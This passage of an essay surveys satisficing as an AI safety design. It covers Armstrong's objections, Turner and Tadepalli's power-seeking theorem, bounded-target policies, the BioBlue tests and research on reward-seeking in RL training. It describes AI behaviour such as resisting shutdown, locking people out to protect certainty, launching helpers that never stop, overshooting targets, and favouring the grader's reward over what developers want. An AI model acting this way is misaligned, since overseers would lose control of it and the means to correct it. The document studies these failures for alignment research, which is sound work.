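Other commenters objected that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no need to change itself. One reply was that if staying as it was always met the target, the machine would never do anything. This is true of a machine that can meet its target by doing nothing, but most useful machines would start below their target and reach it by an ordinary plan. If one plan in five is good enough, a machine drawing plans at random will soon find one. It has a strong reason to rewrite itself only when ordinary plans hardly ever reach the target. A modest target therefore weakens the machine's reason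 to rewrite itself, as well as limiting optimization pressure.

A designer might try to keep the machine satisfied by requiring that its expected utility never fall below the target again. According to the discussion of Armstrong's post, this would fail because the machine could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target. Its expected utility can't fall if it never learns anything new.

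### What a target leaves open

By 2015, Armstrong thought it was a worse problem that a satisficer's target doesn't determine what it does. His example was a machine that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can reach it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The machine would also meet its target if it turned itself into a maximizer that presses the button, sent out a second machine to remake the universe before pressing it, or wrote a huge novel first. Nothing in a satisficer's rule defines the minimum necessary, even though we imagine that a satisficer will do only that.

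A machine above its target doesn't need to become a maximizer, but its rule still permits it to. This is because Armstrong's machine has a standard for what is good enough but no order in which to search its options. For Simon's chooser, that order determines which satisfactory option she takes. The designer of an artificial satisficer can supply such an order, for example by having the machine draw from the plans people would be likely to make, few of which would involve remaking the universe to make a paperclip.

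A satisficer may also build a maximizer to help it, without changing its own program. One commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post noted that a machine that gathers resources without limit is often a simple and effective way to reach a modest goal, and that it may keep running after its builder is satisfied. Another added that the helper needn't be a maximizer to be dangerous. A machine that copies itself and makes paperclips could do great harm without comparing any options.

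Measuring optimization pressure in bits doesn't capture this danger, because bits measure how selectively the machine chose, not how large the effects of its choice are. For a given standard, the pressure is the same whether the machine buys a box of paperclips or builds a factory that never stops.

Capping utility doesn't prevent the problem either, since the first ten paperclips count in full even if the helper goes on to make a billion. A designer could also set an upper limit, so that anything above 11 paperclips counts as a failure, but this works only if the score includes the paperclips the helper makes.

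Armstrong's 2011 post also mentions that a machine with bounded utility might obsessively count the paperclips it already has, a problem like that of the car-painting machine. Suppose a machine's utility is 1 if it has made ten paperclips and 0 otherwise, and there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted. Each recount removes 90% of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises its expected utility by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. If counting has no downside, the machine never has a reason to stop.

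If each recount carries a penalty of 0.0005, the machine stops after two. If more efficient computing cuts the penalty to a tenth of that, it stops after three. Penalizing effort therefore makes the machine stop at a point that changes little as its computing becomes more efficient. But the penalty has to cover every way of becoming more certain. If it applies to recounts but not to locking people out of the room where the machine keeps the paperclips, the machine has a reason to lock them out.

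The table compares the threshold satisficer with the two kinds of bounded maximizer.

| Problem | Threshold satisficer | Capped or probability maximizer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Becoming a plain maximizer | Permitted if it meets the target, and occasionally the only way to meet it | Never an improvement by its own measure |
| Choosing among acceptable plans | Undefined | Undefined only when plans tie |
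| Building a helper that never stops | Permitted if it meets the target | Preferred if it does better by even a tiny amount |
| Piling up certainty | No reason to, once it expects to meet the target | Always a reason to, unless effort counts against it |

### Keeping options open

Even a satisficer that never rewrites itself or builds a helper may tend to avoid being switched off, because a running machine can bring about far more outcomes than one that has been switched off. A 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, for most goals, optimal behaviour in certain environments keeps options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends this result to many other ways of choosing, including satisficing.

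Their main illustration is a simplified game of Pac-Man. If the player turns one way, a ghost kills him. If he turns the other way, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible goals. A maximizer survives under four of them, because death is the best outcome under only two.

Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks at random among all outcomes that reach a threshold, in this case 3. Under the two goals that give death a utility of 0, it certainly survives. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable, so it survives half the time. The satisficer therefore favours survival under two goals, is evenly balanced under four, and never favours death. (The caption to these figures describes every rule shown as strictly favouring survival under two-thirds of the goals, but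 for the satisficer the figures give one-third.)

The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes, A, with a larger set, B, that contains n copies of A. This means that there are n ways of relabelling outcomes that each swap A with part of B and leave the whole list of options and the other copies unchanged. Any utility function can be turned into other versions by shuffling its utilities among the outcomes. Among all these versions, the number that make the satisficer likelier to choose from B than from A is at least n times the number that do the opposite. The proof is that swapping the utilities of A with those of each copy turns each version that favours A into n different versions that favour B.

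In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The maximizer favours survival under four goals and death under two, which just satisfies the theorem. The satisficer favours survival under two goals and death under none.

The theorem also holds for a machine that chooses at random and for one that always picks the worst outcome. Across all six goals, both survive two-thirds of the time on average, as do the maximizer and the satisficer, because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. Satisficing doesn't remove the tendency to keep options open, but optimization doesn't cause it.

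The result assumes that the satisficer's choice depends only on the options' expected utilities, with ties settled at random. Simon's satisficer doesn't fit this assumption, because its choice also depends on the order in which it considers the options. If it always considers the ghost first, it accepts death under the four goals that make death acceptable, and survives under only two. A machine that always considered shutting down first would likewise shut down whenever that was good enough. Turner and Tadepalli's version of the theorem for quantilizers assumes that every option is equally likely in the baseline, which isn't true of a baseline taken from human behaviour.

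The theorem also doesn't apply directly to trained systems. It counts every shuffled version of a goal equally, but developers don't choose goals by shuffling utilities. The goal they set in training is a reward, and Turner and Tadepalli note that rewarding a network changes its behaviour without ensuring that it pursues reward in new situations.

The training method must also be able to produce the behaviour. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the older learning method DQN never leaves the first room, so changing the rewards can't teach it to collect treasure elsewhere. A method that explores better, such as Go-Explore, could probably be redirected this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally easier to redirect, and would therefore tend to produce machines that seek power. They say they haven't proved that such machines will exist.

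### Designs that aim for enough

Turner and Tadepalli cite Simon's 1956 paper for their satisficer, but their satisficer has a complete list of options and does not search. Armstrong's argument relies only on expected utility theory. Neither argument uses the economics of search costs or the psychology of human maximizers, so the evidence about people's stopping rules neither supports nor undermines their conclusions.

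*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) builds directly on Simon. It studies a learning rule for a machine that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. The value of an action is its share of past trials multiplied by how far its average reward is above or below the aspiration level.

Suppose the machine has tried action X 80 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and action Y 20 times, with an average of 0.5. If the aspiration level is 0.4, X has a value of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and Y has a value of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the machine stays with X. If the level is 0.7, both averages fall short. X then has a value of −0.08 and Y has a value of −0.04, so the machine tries Y, which it knows less about.

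The machine can be described as maximizing these values, but they depend on the aspiration level, so that doesn't make it a reward maximizer. Much like Simon's chooser, it explores when its results fall short of the aspiration level and settles when they meet it. If no action can reach the level, it never stops exploring, so the level may need to be adjusted in light of experience.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a machine that aims for a range instead of a minimum. The user chooses one or more quantities to measure and a set of acceptable totals, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. The machine has to make the expected totals fall within that set. Jobst Heitzig, a co-author, leads SatisfIA, a project on such machines.

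At each step, it works out which expected totals are still achievable after each possible action. It then sets a target for each situation that might come next, so that the probability-weighted average of these targets is an acceptable total.

In the game show, this machine could meet an expected total of 9 without rewriting itself. Losing the toss leaves it with 8, so it sets a target of 10 if it wins, because ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, and it therefore refuses the offer of 9. If the required expected total were 8.75, its target after winning would be 9.5, and it would choose between the two prizes with equal probability.

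A range with an upper limit also rules out a helper that never stops producing, provided the machine's measurements include the helper's output and its model of the world predicts that output. Once the expected total lies within the range, the machine has no reason to keep increasing its certainty.

Several actions often fit the target, and Dima and colleagues suggest choosing among them with safety in mind. The machine could favour actions close to those of a default policy learned from people, or avoid situations where it could make the world very unpredictable if it failed. They advise against maximizing any of these safety measures, and prefer to use them only to make the machine more likely to choose some actions than others.

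Because the targets are averages, a machine could meet a target of 10 by taking a gamble that yields 0 or 20 with equal probability. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions with less variable results, though the basic guarantee doesn't require this. The guarantee assumes that the machine has a correct and finite model of its environment, including the probability of every change, and that it never returns to an earlier situation. Dima and colleagues also report preliminary experiments with a single measure, in which the machine learned what it needed without being given the probabilities.

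With one measure, the machine finds the range of achievable totals by working out the policies with the highest and lowest totals. Unlike Simon's satisficer, it finds the best option and then deliberately aims for something else, so its purpose is safety rather than saving effort.

### Language models with a target to keep

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on whether language models respect a bounded target. It tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, on simple tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps for each task. In one task, the model had to keep a randomly fluctuating quantity close to a target, and both models mostly succeeded.

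When they had to manage two such quantities, each with a target of 100, they repeatedly let one run far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity until it was 227 above the target. In another, it raised the amount it added by five at nearly every step until it was adding 325 at a time, and it finished almost 11,000 above the target.

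Another task rewarded the models for accumulating two goods, with diminishing returns for each, so they did best by balancing the two. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a balanced split, but from the eleventh step on it put all ten units into the first good and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint to balance the goods improved performance but did not eliminate such failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the models resemble runaway optimizers. But the models didn't become competent maximizers, as Armstrong feared satisficers might, because a machine that maximized success at the two-target task would have kept both quantities near 100. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider that the models may have been imitating their own earlier answers. A series such as 15, 20, 25 and 30 is easy to continue whether or not doing so serves any goal. The models could see their earlier answers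 but didn't need them for the task, so hiding them would be a good test of this explanation.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each failure occurred, and today's leading models are far more capable than the two they tested. Still, the failures often began only after a long period of correct behaviour, so a shorter test could have missed them.

Their other explanations draw on economics. If training adds up a model's scores for different objectives, putting ten units into one good scores the same as putting five into each of two. If each good is instead worth the square root of its amount, the even split scores about 4.5 and the one-sided split about 3.2. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models with such diminishing returns, but they haven't tested whether it would help.

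### What training favours

A bounded reward doesn't necessarily train a model to stop when it has done enough, because training still favours whatever makes the maximum reward more likely. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, and in half of its attempts it keeps working after reaching an answer that looks good enough. Those attempts pass 80% of the time and the others 60%. If training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the share that keep working rises from 50% to 57% after one round and to 64% after two.

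This calculation uses a simple form of the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In a small simulation, reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to accompany quality still became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. A trait that never appeared in any action couldn't spread, however useful it might have been.

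Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is to work out what earns reward and do that, which helps in every task. A habit of stopping at 100 units helps only in tasks where 100 units is enough. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can also make reward-seeking dominant, even when it is very rare at first.

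The evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions increasingly chose what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This may be because Olmo's training was less varied or less extensive, but the replication didn't test that.

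This research is on the selection process itself, which Koopmans advised economists to study. It doesn't yet show whether a model trained to reach a target will stop there. Researchers could test this by training models with a reward that stops rising at 100 units and varying how accurately the grader counts. If the models learn to maximize their chance of reward, they should stop at 100 when the grader is exact. They should overshoot when it sometimes undercounts, and overshoot more when it is less reliable. A model that had learned to satisfice would stop at about 100 in both cases, as long as that earned the reward often enough.
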